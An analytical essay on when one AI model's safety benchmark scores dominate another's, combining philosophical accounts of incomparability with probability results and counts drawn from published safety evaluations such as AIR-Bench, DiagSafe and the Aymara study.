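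The premise fails for dominance itself, as Chang recognises. A Pareto rule can't rank two states of the world in which two people's well-being is (10, 9) and (9, 10), but raising the 9 in the second state to 10 gives (10, 10), which is better than the first. Similarly, in the AIR-Bench table, GLM would dominate Grok-4 if it gained 0.01 on system and operational risks. Chang therefore limits the argument to comparisons in which people can balance one respect against another. Two models might be on a par in overall safety, but the dominance rule can't establish this from their score vectors.

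The main objection to Chang's argument is that it resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, so repeating the step appears to prove that a single grain is a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that "is comparable with" is vague in the same way as "heap". If so, comparability could disappear somewhere between Talentlessi and Michelangelo even though no single step seems to remove it. Chang defends the argument against vagueness, but Elson thinks this defence covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine it.

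### Vagueness

Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, asks whether Salisbury Cathedral or Stonehenge is more impressive, and thinks there is no determinate answer. On his account, a hard comparison is a borderline case, like whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

Broome develops the idea in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), using a theory of vagueness called supervaluation. A vague word has many permissible exact meanings, and a sentence is definitely true if it is true under all of them. For AI models, each exact meaning of "safer overall" could be one acceptable set of weights. "Qwen3 is safer than Llama 4" is then definitely true on these four measures. "Claude is safer than GPT-5" is true under some weights and false under others, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false. It is still definitely true that one of them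 is safer or they are equally safe, because every set of weights gives one of those results.

Broome's original case relied on a "collapsing principle", which holds that if it is definitely false that A is better than B, but not definitely false that B is better than A, then B is definitely better than A. Luke Elson found a counterexample. When choosing a holiday, Elson prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but France might be better than Ireland, so the principle makes France definitely better. That could be true only if France were definitely large. By the same reasoning, China is definitely better than France, which could be true only if France were definitely not large, so the principle leads to a contradiction.

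Broome now accepts that the principle isn't always true but still thinks vagueness explains hard comparisons. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends the same view without relying on the principle.

Chang raises a more serious objection for AI safety. If Herbert is borderline bald and we have to call him either "bald" or "not bald", we can toss a coin, and somebody who calls him the other hasn't made a mistake. But if one regulator thinks that Claude is safer and another thinks that GPT-5 is, a coin toss won't resolve their disagreement. They can still argue about how bad cyberattacks are compared with abusive content. One could reply that the regulators are only choosing between permissible sets of weights, but Chang points out that disagreements about weights are substantive too.

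This objection seems right about most disagreements over weights, which concern how much harm something does rather than how to use a word. But Chang allows that it can be vague which considerations count. Whether defamation belongs under "safety" may be partly a question about language, and two evaluators could reasonably settle it by agreeing on a definition.

### No comparison at all

The philosopher Joseph Raz describes a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career wouldn't be better than the musical one. Raz concludes that the two careers are incomparable in the strong sense. If Claude and GPT-5 were incomparable in this sense, one could be better on cybersecurity and the other on content, but the question of which is safer overall would have no answer, not even a vague one.

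The view has trouble with very unequal pairs. Talentlessi, a sculptor, is less creative than Mozart, a composer, so a difference in kind can't be enough to prevent comparison. Likewise, Grok-4's only lead over GLM is 0.01 on one domain, and hardly anyone would say that the two can't be compared on overall safety.

Defenders can narrow the claim. Andersson and Herlitz quote conditions from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, including that there are no gross differences in how well each thing meets the standard in its own way. Claude and GPT-5 might satisfy this condition, while GLM and Grok-4 would not. But it is unclear how large a difference must be to count as gross, so the narrower view also has borderline cases.

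### What the dominance rule leaves open

All three accounts are consistent with the conflicting scores. They differ on what the conflict implies about overall safety, and more testing wouldn't settle that. Other philosophers think every comparison has a right answer, though we may be unable to find it. An evaluator who writes that Claude and GPT-5 are "on a par" is asking readers to accept Chang's theory. If the evaluator instead lists which model leads on each criterion and by how much, readers only have to accept the scores.

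The debate affects how we should word the definition of dominance. Many writers say that A dominates B if A is "not worse" on any criterion and better on at least one. With a single number per criterion, "not worse" means the same as "at least as good". But when a criterion consists of several tests with no agreed weights, two models can be incomparable on it, meaning that neither is worse than the other but neither is at least as good. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that the "not worse" version is false because it leads to cycles.

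Suppose, for example, that three models take two tests on each of three criteria:

| Model | Cybersecurity | Privacy | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.6 |
| Q | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.9 |
| R | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.6 |

P is better than Q on cybersecurity and incomparable with it on the other two criteria, so P is "not worse" on any criterion. By the same reasoning, Q beats R because it is better on privacy, and R beats P because it is better on self-harm. Each model would be safer than the next, in a circle. If the definition requires "at least as good" on every criterion, none of the three dominates another.

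### Choosing from the frontier

A regulator may have to approve one model before philosophers agree on which is better. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, observes that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. Standard theories of rational choice require an optimal option, one that is at least as good as every alternative. If neither Claude nor GPT-5 is at least as good as the other, no choice between them would count as rational under these theories. Sen instead requires only a maximal option, one for which there is no better alternative.

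If "better" means dominance, the regulator may approve either Claude or GPT-5, but none of the other six. Two regulators could choose differently without either making a mistake. A regulator who picks GPT-5 can truthfully say that no available model dominates it, but not that it is the safest.

Chang has argued that a choice needs more than this to be rational. When the reasons on each side don't settle the matter, people can create a new reason by committing to something. For instance, a regulator might commit to putting cybersecurity first, which would favour GPT-5.

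A series of maximal choices can leave a company with a model that is worse than one it rejected earlier. Suppose a company can have either Qwen3 or Gemini and picks Gemini. A year later it can keep Gemini or switch to Llama 4, and it switches. Neither choice was dominated by the alternative available at the time, but Llama 4 is worse than Qwen3 in all four domains.

No single set of weights supports both decisions. If the other domains share the remaining weight equally, picking Gemini over Qwen3 makes sense only if system and operational risks get at least about 74% of the total. Picking Llama 4 over Gemini makes sense only if content gets at least half.

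Broome discusses a similar case, based on Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in wartime France choosing between caring for his mother and joining the Free French Forces. The philosophical accounts differ on whether the company chose wrongly. If hard comparisons are vague, it definitely made a wrong choice, because every set of weights counts against at least one of its decisions, though there may be no fact about which one was wrong. If neither model is better and they are definitely not equal, Broome thinks the company may have done nothing wrong. Either way, it could have avoided the loss by writing down its weights before the first choice, or by keeping Qwen3 on its list for the second.

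Using price to decide between incomparable models can also go wrong, as an example about fruit in Andersson and Herlitz shows. Suppose the only models on offer are Qwen3, Gemini and Llama 4, with Llama 4 the cheapest and Qwen3 the most expensive. A buyer who compares them in pairs, and uses price whenever two are incomparable, will pick Llama 4 over Gemini, Gemini over Qwen3, and Qwen3 over Llama 4.

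The buyer can avoid this cycle by first removing every dominated model and then choosing the cheapest of the rest. Qwen3 dominates Llama 4, so Llama 4 is removed and the buyer gets Gemini. But if Qwen3 were withdrawn, the same rule would select Llama 4 instead, even though the buyer would not have bought Qwen3. A buyer who finds this unacceptable can rank all the models by one fixed set of weights that includes price.

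## How quickly dominance disappears as criteria are added

If nearly every model is on the frontier, the dominance rule gives little help to a regulator who may approve any model on it. As criteria are added, more models end up on the frontier. Probability theory gives the exact rate in some simple cases, which are a useful baseline for real tables.

### Two models

Suppose two models have scores on d criteria, with no ties, and we have no reason to expect either model to be better. Suppose also that the criteria are independent, so knowing which model leads on one criterion gives no clue about the others. Each criterion is then like a fair coin toss. Model A leads on all d criteria with probability (1/2)^d, and so does model B. Both can't happen at once, so the probability that one model dominates the other is

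2 × (1/2)^d = 2^(1−d).

If two models are equally likely to score higher on each criterion, independently of the other criteria and with no ties, the chance that one dominates the other is 50% for two criteria, 12.5% for four and 0.2% for ten. Each new criterion halves the chance. The calculation uses only which model scores higher on each criterion, so the spread of the scores doesn't matter.

If each pair had a 12.5% chance of dominance, the 28 pairs in the November 2025 AIR-Bench table would include 3.5 dominance pairs on average. The table has 23 because its models differ so much in how often they refuse.

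A large general advantage makes dominance more likely, but the probability still falls as criteria are added. If A has a 90% chance of leading B on each criterion, independently of the others, it dominates B with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%, on four criteria. This drops to 35% on ten criteria and 12% on twenty.

### The expected size of the frontier

Let M(n, d) be the average number of frontier models among n models with d independent criteria and no ties. With one criterion only the top scorer is on the frontier, so M(n, 1) = 1. For more criteria, there is a recursion:

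M(n, d) = M(1, d−1)/1 + M(2, d−1)/2 + … + M(n, d−1)/n.

The recursion comes from ranking the models from best to worst on the last criterion. Only the i − 1 models ranked above the model in position i can dominate it, and one of them does so exactly when it also leads on all of the other d − 1 criteria. The model in position i is therefore on the frontier of the whole set exactly when it is on the frontier of the first i models on those d − 1 criteria. That smaller frontier has M(i, d−1) members on average. Because the criteria are independent, each of the i models is equally likely to be a member, so the model in position i is on the frontier with probability M(i, d−1)/i. Adding these probabilities over all positions gives the average size of the whole frontier.

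With two criteria, the formula for the expected frontier size reduces to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 3.6 for 20 models. For two models and d criteria, it gives 2 − 2^(1−d). This matches the coin-toss result, because the frontier has two members unless one model dominates the other.

The table shows the average frontier size for 8 models (the number in the November 2025 table), 20 models, and 66 models (the number on HELM's AIR-Bench leaderboard).

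| Models | 2 criteria | 3 criteria | 4 criteria | 5 criteria | 10 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 11.0 | 14.2 | 19.7 |
| 66 | 4.8 | 12.2 | 22.4 | 33.5 | 63.0 |

With five independent criteria, a buyer who discards the dominated models from a list of 20 still has about 14 left on average. With ten criteria, the buyer will usually discard none or one. Individual tables vary. For 20 models and two criteria, the standard deviation of the frontier size is 1.4.

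Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel (1966), in *On the distribution of the number of admissible points*, studied the frontier of a random sample, calling a point "admissible" if no other point dominates it. Computer scientists later needed the number of points on the frontier to predict how long a program takes to find them. Bentley, Kung and colleagues (1978), in *On the average number of maxima in a set of vectors*, derived a recursion for the average of this number.

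### A popular approximation and its limits

Many papers replace the recursion with a formula:

M(n, d) ≈ (ln n)^(d−1) / (d−1)!

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula becomes exact, in relative terms, as the number of models grows without limit while the number of criteria stays fixed. At realistic sizes it is poor. For 20 models and two to five criteria it gives 3.0, 4.5, 4.5 and 3.4, when the correct values are 3.6, 7.3, 11.0 and 14.2. For ten criteria it gives 0.05 of a model, which is impossible because a frontier always has at least one member. Even for a million models and four criteria it gives 440 instead of 509.

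The formula fails because it rises with d only until d − 1 reaches about ln n and then falls, while the true average keeps rising. For 20 models ln n is 3.0 and for 66 it is 4.2, so the formula already goes wrong for a safety table with four or five criteria. *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2021) proves that ln n is also a threshold for the frontier itself. The chance that a given model is on the frontier shrinks towards zero if the number of criteria grows more slowly than ln n, and approaches 1 if it grows faster. The paper also gives a closed formula for this chance, but its calculations use the recursion because the closed formula adds and subtracts large numbers that nearly cancel, which magnifies rounding errors.

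With still more criteria, dominance disappears from the table entirely. In each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, one model dominates the other with probability 2^(1−d), so the expected number of dominance pairs is n(n − 1)/2^d. This drops to about 1 when 2^d is about n², or d ≈ 2.885 ln n. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) proves that this is the exact threshold for large n. When d is well below it, the number of dominated models grows without limit, and when d is well above it, there are almost surely none. The threshold is between eight and nine criteria for 20 models and about twelve for 66 models. With 20 models and ten criteria, the expected number of dominance pairs is 0.37, and the chance that the table has none is roughly 70%.

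### Correlated criteria

Real criteria are rarely independent. A correlation of 1 between two criteria means their scores rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. Deriving formulas requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed, usually that they follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve extended to several criteria).

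For two criteria with correlation ρ, the probability that one of two randomly chosen models dominates the other is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

*Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo, 2020) credits W. F. Sheppard with the underlying result, which gives the probability that two correlated normal variables are both positive. Here the variables are A's leads over B on each criterion. After rescaling to remove the correlation, the pair of leads is a point equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Both leads are positive when the point falls inside a wedge of 90° + arcsin(ρ), so the probability that A dominates is this angle divided by 360°. B is equally likely to dominate, so doubling this probability gives the formula.

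The formula gives 50% at ρ = 0, as before, 67% at ρ = 0.5, and 80% at ρ = 0.8. Dominance is certain only at ρ = 1.

For two criteria without ties, the share of dominance pairs can be calculated from Kendall's τ without assuming a bell curve. Kendall's τ, a common measure of agreement between rankings, is the share of pairs that both criteria put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Pairs in the same order are dominance pairs, so their share is (1 + τ)/2. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares two cybersecurity benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, on the same 10 models and reports a τ of 0.29 for scoring vulnerabilities and 0.24 for identifying attackers. On either skill, between 60% and 65% of pairs would therefore show dominance across the two benchmarks. Those shares are low for two tests of the same skill, especially since a single component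 explained 95% of the variance in the study's scores. This can happen when strong and weak models are easy to tell apart but models of similar strength change order between tests.

### Ten criteria with a correlation of one half

When every pair of criteria has correlation 1/2, the probability of dominance on d criteria is 2/(d + 1). For ten criteria, that is 18%, compared with 0.2% if the criteria are independent.

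The proof needs no integrals. Let X₀, X₁, …, X_d be independent normal variables with mean zero and the same variance, and let Dᵢ = Xᵢ − X₀ for i from 1 to d. Any two of these differences share only the term X₀, so their covariance is the variance of X₀. Each difference has twice that variance, so their correlation is 1/2. A joint normal distribution with mean zero depends only on its variances and correlations, so the D's have the same joint distribution as A's leads over B on d criteria, apart from the scale of each criterion, which doesn't affect which model is ahead.

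All D's are positive exactly when X₀ is the smallest of the d + 1 variables. Each variable is equally likely to be the smallest, so A dominates with probability 1/(d + 1). B dominates when X₀ is the largest, which has the same probability.

For other equal correlations, Pinasco and colleagues quote a formula that requires numerical integration. The table below gives results from this formula for four and ten criteria at correlations of 0.22 and 0.8.

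| Correlation between criteria | 2 criteria | 4 criteria | 10 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.22 | 57% | 24% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 40% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 63% | 46% |

When criteria are positively correlated, the probability of dominance falls more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of criteria rather than exponentially. Under independence, each new criterion halves the probability. Pinasco and colleagues show that if every pair of criteria has the same positive correlation ρ, the probability falls roughly like d^(1 − 1/ρ) when the number of criteria d is large, ignoring logarithmic factors. At a correlation of 0.5, doubling the number of criteria about halves the probability, and at 0.8, doubling reduces it by only about a sixth.

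Real correlations are not all equal, and for four or more criteria there is no simple exact formula. *On the Approximability of Boolean Max-k-CSP* (2026), a paper on the theory of algorithms, proves a lower bound that works for almost any set of correlations. In the present terms, the probability of dominance is at least

2^(1−d) × exp((d − s)/π),

where s is the sum of all the entries in the inverse of the correlation matrix. For independent criteria s equals d and the bound is exact. For four criteria with correlations of 0.5 it guarantees 27%, when the true figure is 40%.

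### How strongly safety scores are correlated

Scores from a single test can be closely related. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed models' responses to MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages. It found that one factor explained most of the pattern across types of harm, and concluded that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism. Categories from one such test should therefore produce many dominance pairs, as the four AIR-Bench domains do.

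Correlations between scores from different tests can be much lower. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for AI agents, found a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks. According to the table above, with four criteria correlated that weakly, one model would dominate the other in about a quarter of pairs.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) estimated ability scores for 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variance, and three factors explained 77%. Strictness in refusing harmful requests correlated at 0.65 with a factor for context-dependent harm and at 0.01 with a factor based on TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer. If scores on these factors were normally distributed, one model would dominate the other in about 73% of pairs compared on strictness and context-dependent harm, and in about 50% of pairs compared on strictness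 and the TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer factor.

How quickly dominance disappears also depends on the type of harm. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) tested 13 open-source models on every combination of prompts and scoring methods from five benchmarks. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. Two tests of fraud should therefore leave fewer pairs of models incomparable than two tests of privacy.

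Some of the weak correlation comes from measurement. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own model rankings with HELM's on the same benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten of them but 0.25 on four where models had to write an answer that exactly matched a label. The low correlation is probably because the two projects prompted the models differently. If formatting alone can reorder models on one benchmark, it can make models incomparable across two. A low rate of dominance is therefore weak evidence that models face real trade-offs between kinds of safety.

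### Negative correlation

Dominance is rarer than under independence when models that do better on one criterion tend to do worse on another. For two criteria, the arcsine formula gives a 33% chance that one model dominates the other at a correlation of −0.5, and zero at −1.

The standard example of conflicting criteria in AI safety is refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found a factor with three benchmarks of harmful requests at one end and OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for excessive refusal, at the other. Developers can often raise a model's score on one kind of test by changing how readily it refuses, but this lowers its score on the other kind. A table that includes both kinds will have fewer dominance pairs than one with harmful requests alone.

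Many criteria can't all be strongly negatively correlated with each other. If every pair among d criteria has the same correlation, that correlation can't be lower than −1/(d − 1), which is −0.33 for four criteria and −0.11 for ten. At that limit, every model has the same total score once the criteria are scaled to have equal variance. No model can then dominate another, because it would need a higher total.

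### Ties and coarse grades

The results so far assume no ties, but many safety reports use only a few grades, or just pass and fail. A model can tie with another on some criteria and still dominate it, as long as it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, so ties usually make dominance more common.

Let t be the chance that two models tie on a given criterion, again with independent criteria. A is at least as good as B on that criterion with probability (1 + t)/2, and at least as good on all d with probability ((1 + t)/2)^d. This includes the case where they tie on everything, which has probability t^d and doesn't count as dominance. Subtracting that and doubling the result to include B gives

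2 × [((1 + t)/2)^d − t^d].

Ties make dominance more likely. With four criteria, the probability of dominance is 12.5% without ties, 26% with five equally common grades, 37% with three, and 51% with pass/fail tests that half the models pass. With ten such tests, the probability is 11%, compared with 0.2% without ties.

Coarse grades make more pairs of models comparable by discarding information. Suppose model A scores 0.96 and 0.71 on two criteria, model B scores 0.84 and 0.79, and the cut-offs for grades A, B and C are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Neither model dominates on the raw scores. By grade, model A has an A and a C and model B has a B and a C, so model A dominates. Model B's lead of 0.08 on the second criterion is lost because both scores fall in grade C. Rounding can also turn dominance into a tie, but it can't make two models incomparable if one dominated the other, because it never reverses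 the order of two scores.

Most pairs of models tie on an easy test. If 90% of models pass each of four independent tests, 45% of pairs tie on all four, one model dominates the other in 47%, and the remaining 8% are incomparable.

The frontier shrinks as well. For 20 models on four pass/fail tests, each with a 50% pass rate, a formula from Jacobovic and Zuk gives an average frontier of 2.9 models instead of 11.0. In about 72% of such tables, at least one model passes all four tests, and the frontier then consists only of models with perfect records, which are tied.

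*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to prefer answers that dominate others on a set of pass/fail checks. The model learns nothing from a group of answers if none dominates another, which the paper lists as the method's main limitation.

One of their experiments had 60 checks per program. If the checks were independent and programs passed half of them, one program in a given pair would dominate the other about 6 times in 100 million. The method still learned to write fully correct programs with at least 90% probability after sampling roughly 100,000 programs. It could do so because the checks were far from independent. Each program had only three branches, so changing one branch could make many more checks pass at once. When a few underlying features determine most of the results, the number of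 criteria can be a poor guide to how rare dominance will be.

### Why the leading models are hardest to rank

People who compare AI models usually look at the top of a leaderboard, where the models have similar overall scores. Selecting models this way makes dominance rare, even when the criteria are strongly positively correlated across all models.

For two criteria, we can describe each model by its level, which is the average of its two scores, and its lean, which is how far the first score is above that average. Take nine models, one for each combination of a level of 60, 70 or 80 and a lean of −4, 0 or +4:

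| Level | Lean −4 | Lean 0 | Lean +4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | (76, 84) | (80, 80) | (84, 76) |
| 70 | (66, 74) | (70, 70) | (74, 66) |
| 60 | (56, 64) | (60, 60) | (64, 56) |

Across all nine models, the correlation between the two criteria is 0.72. Every model dominates every model in a lower row, and models in the same row are incomparable, so 27 of the 36 pairs show dominance. Within the top row alone, the correlation is −1 and no pair shows dominance, even though the criteria and scores are unchanged. This is because the models in that row differ in how their scores are balanced between the two criteria, but not in overall level.

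One model dominates another only if its level is higher and the gap between their levels is at least as large as the gap between their leans. If the two gaps are equal, the models tie on one criterion and the model with the higher level still dominates. Filtering models by overall score narrows the gaps in level but not the gaps in lean.

Statisticians call this kind of effect Berkson's bias. *Taming Entanglement* (2025) traces the name to Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic who described the effect in the 1940s. The bias requires no causal link between the variables. *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026) illustrates this with the binary digits of π and e, which have no apparent relationship. If you keep only the positions where exactly one of the two digits is a 1, knowing either digit tells you the other.

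The effect of fixing the total exactly follows from a standard formula, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets as an exercise. For normal variables Y and Z with correlation r, the correlation among cases with the same value of X is

(r − r₁r₂) / (√(1 − r₁²) × √(1 − r₂²)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of Y and Z with X. Let Y and Z be two of four criteria, all with the same spread and with correlations of 0.5, and let X be the total. Each criterion's squared correlation with the total is 0.625, so the result is (0.5 − 0.625)/0.375, or −1/3. That is the lowest common correlation four criteria can have.

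Total scores vary somewhat within a real shortlist, so the effect is weaker but still large. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution, every pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.5, and the shortlist is the top tenth of models by total score. With two criteria, the correlation within the shortlist is −0.33, and the chance that one model dominates another falls from 67% among all models to 36% within the shortlist. With four criteria, the correlation is about −0.04 and the chance falls from 40% to 10%, slightly lower than it would be among all models if the criteria were independent.

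Developers add to this selection if they hold back models whose overall results would look weaker than their rivals'. Even so, dominance can occur at the top, as it did with GLM 5.1 in the July 2026 AIR-Bench table. Scores near the maximum have little room to differ, and publishing them to two decimals produces many ties.

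## How often tested AI models dominate one another

With ten criteria, one model would dominate the other in about 1 in 500 pairs of models if the criteria were independent, and in nearly half of all pairs if the criteria all had a correlation of 0.8 with one another. Among published safety results, AIR-Bench is near the top of this range, with 23 dominance pairs out of 28, but its four criteria come from a single test of refusals. The sources don't count dominance pairs, so this count and those below are calculated from the published scores.

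### Eleven models on DiagSafe

DiagSafe, the test by Li and colleagues that judges each answer by criteria written for its prompt, has 3,489 prompts in Chinese and English. About two thirds are plain harmful requests or well-known types of jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's refusals). The rest place a harmful request inside an ordinary-looking task. Li and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, without extra filters, so the results don't cover closed models such as Claude or the safeguards that companies add around their models.

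The score in each category is the unsafe rate, the share of answers that break at least one safety criterion, so lower is safer. On the 11 broad categories, one model dominates the other in 37 of the 55 pairs (67%). If scores in the 11 categories were independent, the expected number of such pairs would be about 0.05.

The three models on the frontier are Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.5-397B and GPT-OSS-120B, with overall unsafe rates of 7.8%, 8.5% and 12.1%. Each Qwen model dominates all eight models outside the frontier, but GPT-OSS-120B dominates only five of them. It is safer than DeepSeek-V4-Pro in ten categories, but the two are incomparable because GPT-OSS-120B has a higher unsafe rate for manipulation, 17.9% compared with 17.6%. The percentages suggest that this category has about 80 prompts, so changing one answer would shift a model's rate by more than this gap.

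Li and colleagues also divide the 11 categories into 34 narrower ones. On these, the number of pairs in which one model dominates the other falls to 24 of 55, or 44%, and Gemma-4-31B joins the frontier despite an overall unsafe rate of 27.4%. Qwen3.6-27B is safer than Gemma in every category except biological weapons and chemical weapons. Judging by the percentages, Gemma gave one fewer unsafe answer in each of those two, out of 50 to 60 prompts. Gemma also has the highest unsafe rate of all 11 models on implicit bias, so it doesn't dominate any of them.

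### Near-equals and distant pairs

One would expect strong models to dominate weak ones and the leading models to be incomparable with each other. Sorting the DiagSafe pairs by the gap between their overall unsafe rates tests this:

| Gap in overall unsafe rate | Pairs | Dominance pairs, 11 categories | Dominance pairs, 34 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 percentage points | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 to 10 points | 10 | 3 | 1 |
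| Over 10 points | 34 | 34 | 23 |

On the broad categories, one model dominates the other in every pair whose overall unsafe rates differ by more than 10 points, and in no pair whose rates differ by less than 5. This fits well with the expectation that a model dominates those far below it. The expectation that the top models are incomparable also holds, but it is too narrow, because models with nearly equal rates are incomparable at every level of the table. The two Llama models at the bottom, with overall unsafe rates of 41.9% and 42.2%, are incomparable, as are the two Qwen models at the top.

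The differences between near-equals can be large: Kimi-K2.6, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have unsafe rates of 17.8%, 26.0% and 11.6% on radiological and nuclear risks.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 frontier models in scenarios with conflicting instructions, simulated tools and escalating conversations. Models that scored high in one category tended to score high in others, a correlation that would produce this kind of pattern. But even the top models had gaps in particular categories, and between models at nearly the same level, those gaps determine whether either dominates the other.

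### When the tests are of different kinds

All the DiagSafe categories use the same kind of prompt and the same judge. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro…*, combined four kinds of evaluation. The team, led from Fudan University in Shanghai, published the results in January 2026. For text, it tested five models on:

- five existing safety benchmarks
- 100 harmful requests, each combined with 30 known jailbreak methods
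- two multilingual datasets, covering 18 languages between them, in which the model has to judge whether a text is safe
- questions based on three sets of rules: the US NIST framework for managing AI risk, the EU AI Act, and Singapore's FEAT principles for finance.

The scores below are percentages, and higher is safer.

| Model | Benchmarks | Jailbreaks | Multilingual | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
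| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 54.3 | 77.5 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1 | 41.2 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2 | 33.4 | 64.0 | 77.1 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1 | 31.4 | 51.8 | 64.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6 | 46.4 | 61.8 | 46.0 |

Grok's multilingual score here is the average of its four detailed results. The source's summary gives 45.97, which is probably a copying error because it is identical to Grok's compliance score. Either figure gives the same number of dominance pairs.

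One model dominates the other in five of the ten pairs. GPT-5.2 dominates all four rivals, and Gemini dominates Doubao. The other five pairs are incomparable. Grok is in three of them because it ranks last on benchmarks and compliance but second on resisting jailbreaks.

GPT-5.2's clear lead depends on averaging within each kind of evaluation. The number of dominance pairs changes a lot when the separate scores are the criteria:

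| Criteria | Dominance pairs out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Three measures of safety under jailbreaks | 10 |
| Three sets of rules | 9 |
| Four multilingual scores | 5 |
| Five safety benchmarks | 4 |
| All 15 scores | 1 |

When all 15 scores are compared, the only remaining case of dominance is GPT-5.2 over Grok. GPT-5.2 no longer dominates Gemini because of a single question on BBQ, a test of social bias, where it got 98 out of 100 right and Gemini got 99. It fails to dominate Doubao only because of ALERT, a set of harmful prompts, where Doubao gave three more safe answers out of 100. It also doesn't dominate Qwen3-VL, which did better on one of the multilingual judging tasks.

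The three jailbreak measures order all five models identically, unsurprisingly, since they summarise results from the same attacks. One counts all safe answers, another counts the requests on which a model withstood every attack, and the third counts those on which it withstood the three most effective attacks. The five benchmarks have less in common. BBQ, for example, is a multiple-choice test, so a model can't do well on it by refusing a lot.

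There are two reasons to be careful with these counts. First, the multilingual evaluation measures a model's skill as a content moderator, so someone comparing the safety of the models' own answers might leave it out. Without it, there would still be five dominance pairs on the averaged scores. Second, Ma and colleagues used an open-source Qwen model to filter out easy prompts from three of the benchmarks, including BBQ, which may have left prompts that are unusually hard for Qwen models. Qwen3-VL scored 45% on BBQ, against 70% for Grok. It beats Grok on the other four benchmarks, so it would dominate Grok on the benchmarks if BBQ were excluded.

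The order can also change when the input includes images. On the study's two image-and-text evaluations, Qwen3-VL dominates Gemini, although the two are incomparable on text. GPT-5.2 dominates both, and all three dominate Grok. The study also compared two image generators on three evaluations, and Nano Banana Pro dominates Seedream 4.5.

Adding usefulness as a criterion can remove even more dominance pairs than adding a new kind of safety test. Li and colleagues later ran five newer models on DiagSafe and published separate unsafe rates for its two groups of prompts. On those two criteria, one model dominates the other in eight of the ten pairs, and Qwen3.8-27B dominates the other four models. With usefulness as a third criterion, only three dominance pairs remain. Qwen3.8-27B averages 2.23 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 3, slightly below Hy4-Preview (2.27), Kimi-K3 (2.31) and GLM-5.3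 (2.37), so it no longer dominates them.

### Twenty models on the Aymara matrix

An older study, *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025), covers more models. It used the Aymara testing platform to compare commercial models in ten domains, from misinformation to self-harm. The platform turned a written policy for each domain into 25 prompts and scored the answers automatically. Contreras discarded prompts that the scorer had judged inconsistently, which left 226. A human rater who checked a sample of the answers agreed with the automatic scores 93% of the time.

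Average safety ranged from 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R, and no provider led in every domain. The models did best on misinformation, with an average of 95.7%, and worst on privacy and impersonation, with 24.3%.

Each model's summary statistics are enough to identify many incomparable pairs, even without its ten separate scores. If model A dominates model B, then A has a higher average, and A's lowest, median and highest scores are each at least as high as B's. So if A has the higher average but its lowest, median or highest score is below B's, the two models are incomparable.

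These checks show that 45 of the 190 pairs are incomparable. Command R is in at least one more incomparable pair. It had the lowest overall average but scored 90.9% on misinformation, while the worst model in that domain scored 77.3% and had a higher overall average. At least 46 pairs (24%) are therefore incomparable, so dominance holds in at most 76%. The share of pairs with dominance is probably lower, because two models can pass all these checks and still each lead in different domains.

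The two models with the highest averages, Claude Haiku 3.5 (86.2%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (86.0%), are incomparable. Sonnet had the higher median, but Haiku's lowest domain score was 45.5%, compared with 31.8% for Sonnet. No single model in this set is best, because a model that dominated all the others would have the highest average, and Haiku does not dominate Sonnet.

Some incomparable pairs are far apart on average. Grok 3 came 13th, with an average of 68.7% and a lowest domain score of 40.9%. Ten of the twelve models above it scored below 40.9% in at least one domain, so they can't dominate it. One of these was Claude Sonnet 4, whose average was 17 points higher than Grok 3's, so the ten-point rule from DiagSafe doesn't hold for every test.

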